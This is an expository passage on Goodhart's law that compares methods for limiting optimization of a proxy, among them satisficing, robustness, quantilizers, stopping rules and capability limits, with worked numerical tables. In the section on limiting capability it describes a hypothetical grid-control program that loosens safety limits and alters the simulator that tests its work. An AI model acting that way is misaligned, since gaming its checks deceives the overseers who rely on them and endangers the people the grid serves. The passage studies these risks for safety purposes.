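Consider the hiring committee whose test has a correlation of 0.5 with candidates' value. If it has no limit on the number of candidates, a fixed aspiration level gives these results:

| Score required | Candidates tested on average | Expected value of the person hired |
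|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 44 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 741 | 1.64 |

Raising the required score from 2 to 3 adds 0.45 to the expected value but takes nearly 700 more tests. With only 20 candidates, a committee that requires a score of 1.5 will find nobody about a quarter of the time.

An adjustable level avoids most of these failures. The committee could demand a score of 2 from the first five candidates, 1.5 from the next five, then 1, then 0.5, and hire the last candidate if nobody qualifies. On average, it would test about 12 people and hire someone worth 0.78, compared with 0.93 if it tested all 20 and hired the top scorer. Testing exactly 12 and hiring the top scorer would yield slightly more, 0.81, but only if earlier candidates wait for an answer.

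The committee can do this without knowing the distribution of scores, because it learns from experience whether its standard is too high. But it learns only how easily candidates reach the required score, so it will raise its standard when high scorers are easy to find, even if the questions have leaked.

### Satisfied by the wrong thing

Satisficing affects when a search stops, but the agent still measures the same thing. In Neth's example, an agent that measures only happiness might accept any state where happiness is 4. Resources then allow beauty to be anywhere from 0 to 2, so the target is between 4 and 6. A satisficer that accepts the state with no beauty reaches only 4, while an agent that maximizes happiness reaches 4.25.

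A lower standard makes better outcomes possible. With happiness at 3.5, the target can be as high as 6.62, close to the maximum of 6.64, or as low as 3.5 if beauty falls to zero. The result depends on where the agent starts and how it searches. If it starts with both features at 3 and changes only what it must, beauty stays at 3 and the target reaches 6.5.

Chicago's schools faced a standard of this kind, since they could avoid probation without maximizing their scores. Teachers could still meet the standard by changing answer sheets. A modest standard reduces the incentive to cheat for schools that have already passed it, but the incentive remains strong for a school just below it.

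Simon's model also allows a separate standard for each of several features. This can protect a feature the proxy omits if the agent can tell whether that feature is acceptable, which is often easier than measuring it. For example, a department might be unable to score originality but still recognize a paper that has none. If nobody can make that judgement, adding a standard for the feature won't help.

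### Robustness as a proxy for the chance of success

A satisficer that can evaluate several acceptable options still has to choose among them. Ben-Haim, in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, considers an agent that chooses the option whose outcome stays acceptable under the largest error in its estimates. It doesn't need to know how likely any error is. If r is an action, q the unknown quantity, Q(h) the set of values that q can take when errors are no larger than h, and G the resulting loss, then the robustness of r is

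ĥ(r) = the largest h for which G(r, q) ≤ G_c for every q in Q(h).

G_c is the largest loss the agent can accept, so it plays the part of an aspiration level.

Suppose an animal needs at least 5 units of energy to survive until its next meal. It expects 10 units from patch A and 7 from patch B, but A is less predictable. The actual yields are 10 + 4q and 7 + q, where q is zero if the estimates are right. Patch A provides enough if q is at least −1.25, and B if q is at least −2. Patch B is therefore more robust, although A has the higher expected yield.

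Ben-Haim's *proxy theorems* give conditions under which the most robust action is also the one most likely to succeed. The example meets these conditions because any q that is good enough for A is also good enough for B. If q is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the animal survives 89 per cent of the time at A and 98 per cent at B, but it could correctly choose B without knowing these figures.

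The two rankings can differ if the options are prone to different kinds of error. Suppose a competitor empties patch B one time in ten, and the animal's model leaves this out. B's calculated robustness is still 2, but the chance of surviving there falls to 88 per cent, slightly below A's. Ben-Haim acknowledges that greater robustness does not always mean a greater chance of success, and that early work suggested that guaranteeing this link would require very strict conditions. He argues that his own conditions are loose enough to cover many economic decisions.

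Which patch is more robust also depends on how much energy the animal requires. If it needs more than 6 units, A becomes more robust, and if it requires the full 10, A's robustness is zero, because aiming for the best estimated outcome leaves no room for error in the estimate. This supports satisficing when the agent measures the right thing imprecisely. But if the food in patch B is poisonous, a robust supply of energy doesn't protect the animal.

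### Sampling from ordinary actions

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that limits harm without having to recognize it. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a typical employee would take. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, weighted by how common each ordinarily is.

Each action that remains becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. If harm is never negative, it follows that

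expected harm ≤ (ordinary expected harm) / q.

If ordinary actions cause an average harm of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the bound is 0.1. This bound holds even if every harmful action has a very high score, and it covers harm to features that the proxy leaves out.

A tighter bound comes with weaker selection. The last column below is for a score and a target that have a correlation of 0.5 and are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

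| Fraction kept, q | Bound on expected harm | Expected value of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.33 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.68 |

Selecting from the top hundredth instead of the top tenth increases the benefit by about half and the possible harm tenfold. Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee, because it can make an ordinary action at most n times as likely, so the best of 100 answers has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. A limit on relative entropy gives no such guarantee. In the example of the answer with a mistaken score of 10,000, training made that answer 10,000 times as likely, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have made it at most 100 times as likely.

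The quantilizer depends on ordinary actions being fairly safe. If their average harm were 0.05, the bound on expected harm at q = 0.01 would be 5, which is no guarantee when the worst possible harm is 1. The bound also weakens over repeated decisions. An agent that quantilizes two decisions separately at q = 0.01 can make a harmful combination 10,000 times as likely. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this but requires a distribution of ordinary plans. The quantilizer also can't discover a good action that nobody would ordinarily take.

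### Stopping when the target begins to fall

An agent that can watch the target can decide when to stop as it goes along. In one version, which Neth calls "chill optimization", the agent maximizes its best proxy until it notices that things are getting worse, then stops and looks for a better proxy. The agent only needs to know whether the target is going up or down, not to measure it.

If such an agent started with happiness and beauty both at 3, it would ideally stop when happiness reached about 3.58. If it noticed the decline only when happiness reached 4, it would have gained nothing.

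Neth admits that recognizing a decline is hard. The effects of pursuing a proxy may come late, and the target may fall for another reason, such as a natural disaster, even while pursuing the proxy is helping. An institution may also be legally bound to continue the pursuit. The method doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since the target may start to fall at once.

In 2024, Karwowski and colleagues developed a method that uses geometry to decide when to stop, without measuring the target. It compares the direction in which the proxy rises fastest with the direction in which the target does. A step raises the target if it is less than 90 degrees from the target's direction. So if the two directions are at most 45 degrees apart, every step less than 45 degrees from the proxy's direction raises the target. An agent can follow the proxy's direction until it reaches the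 edge of what is feasible and has to turn. In this case, it should stop when continuing would mean moving 45 degrees or more away from the proxy's direction.

In Neth's example the arrows are exactly 45 degrees apart. The agent raises happiness to 3.58, where its resources run out. Continuing would mean turning 56 degrees, so it stops at the same point as an agent that could see the target. If it wrongly believed the arrows were at most 30 degrees apart, it would allow itself to turn up to 60 degrees and continue to 3.66. The target would fall only from 6.58 to 6.54, so a moderate mistake about the angle does little harm here.

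A penalty on relative entropy can have the same effect as stopping early. In the reinforcement-learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from the original, and the penalty made the model settle sooner. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Marklund and colleagues argue that a highly capable agent needs an impractically detailed objective, but they also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can supply, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure will lead to a better outcome than an agent with no information could expect.

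In their model, the agent starts with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. It then shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores, S. A parameter λ sets how strongly it shifts, and each policy's probability grows in proportion to e^(λS), as in the model by Ortega and colleagues.

In an example with 1,000 such policies, 100 are useful, with a value and a proxy score of 1, and 899 have a value and a proxy score of 0. The last one has a value of −10 but a mistaken proxy score of 2.

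| Pressure, λ | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −0.61 |
| 5 | −5.4 |

At moderate pressure, the agent picks a useful policy more often and the harmful one rarely. At high pressure, the single mistake in the proxy leads the agent to pick the harmful policy almost always, and the expected value approaches −10.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with software that runs an electricity grid and must reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable program could loosen the safety limits that trigger them. It could also change the simulator that tests its work. A program that acted at random would be unlikely to do either.

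The theorem requires that some of the initial policies are in fact better than others. It proves that a suitable proxy and a suitable level of pressure exist but doesn't identify them, and a designer who picks the wrong level may get no benefit or cause a disaster. Limiting the agent also rules out valuable results that only a more capable agent could achieve.

### What each method requires in advance

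All these methods replace the problem of measuring the target with a different demand for knowledge.

| Method | What its user has to know |
|---|---|
| Satisficing by a proxy | A standard at which meeting the proxy still usually means a good outcome |
| Choosing the most robust option | What outcome is good enough, and what errors are possible; for the best chance of success, also that a proxy theorem applies |
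| Quantilizing | A distribution of ordinary actions that rarely do serious harm |
| Limiting relative entropy | That very large errors are rare, and how far the data support further selection |
| Stopping by the angle | The largest possible angle between the proxy and the target |
| Stopping when the target falls | Nothing precise beforehand, but whether the target is rising or falling at each stage |
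| Limiting capability | Roughly how much pressure the proxy can bear |

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anyone can know how much optimization is safe for general-purpose AI systems. The developers' real goal has no exact mathematical form, so nobody can work out how the proxy's errors behave at the extreme or where more optimization becomes harmful. They conclude that developers need to set a firm limit on optimization, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what a model can represent.

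Uncertainty about where the breaking point lies is a good reason for caution, but it also means that nobody can be sure a given limit lies below it. Maier and colleagues also treat harmful over-optimization as a plausible default, based on results proved for particular distributions. But Majka and El-Mhamdi found both harmful and benign cases, depending on how the errors relate to the target.

For narrower tasks, a developer may be able to find the turning point by experiment. The best-of-n curve held at 60 times the number of answers used to choose it, though only with a model standing in for people. A developer could ask people to judge a small sample of answers at several levels of pressure and stop when their ratings level off. This works only if people can recognize a worse answer and the harm at the next level is small enough to undo.
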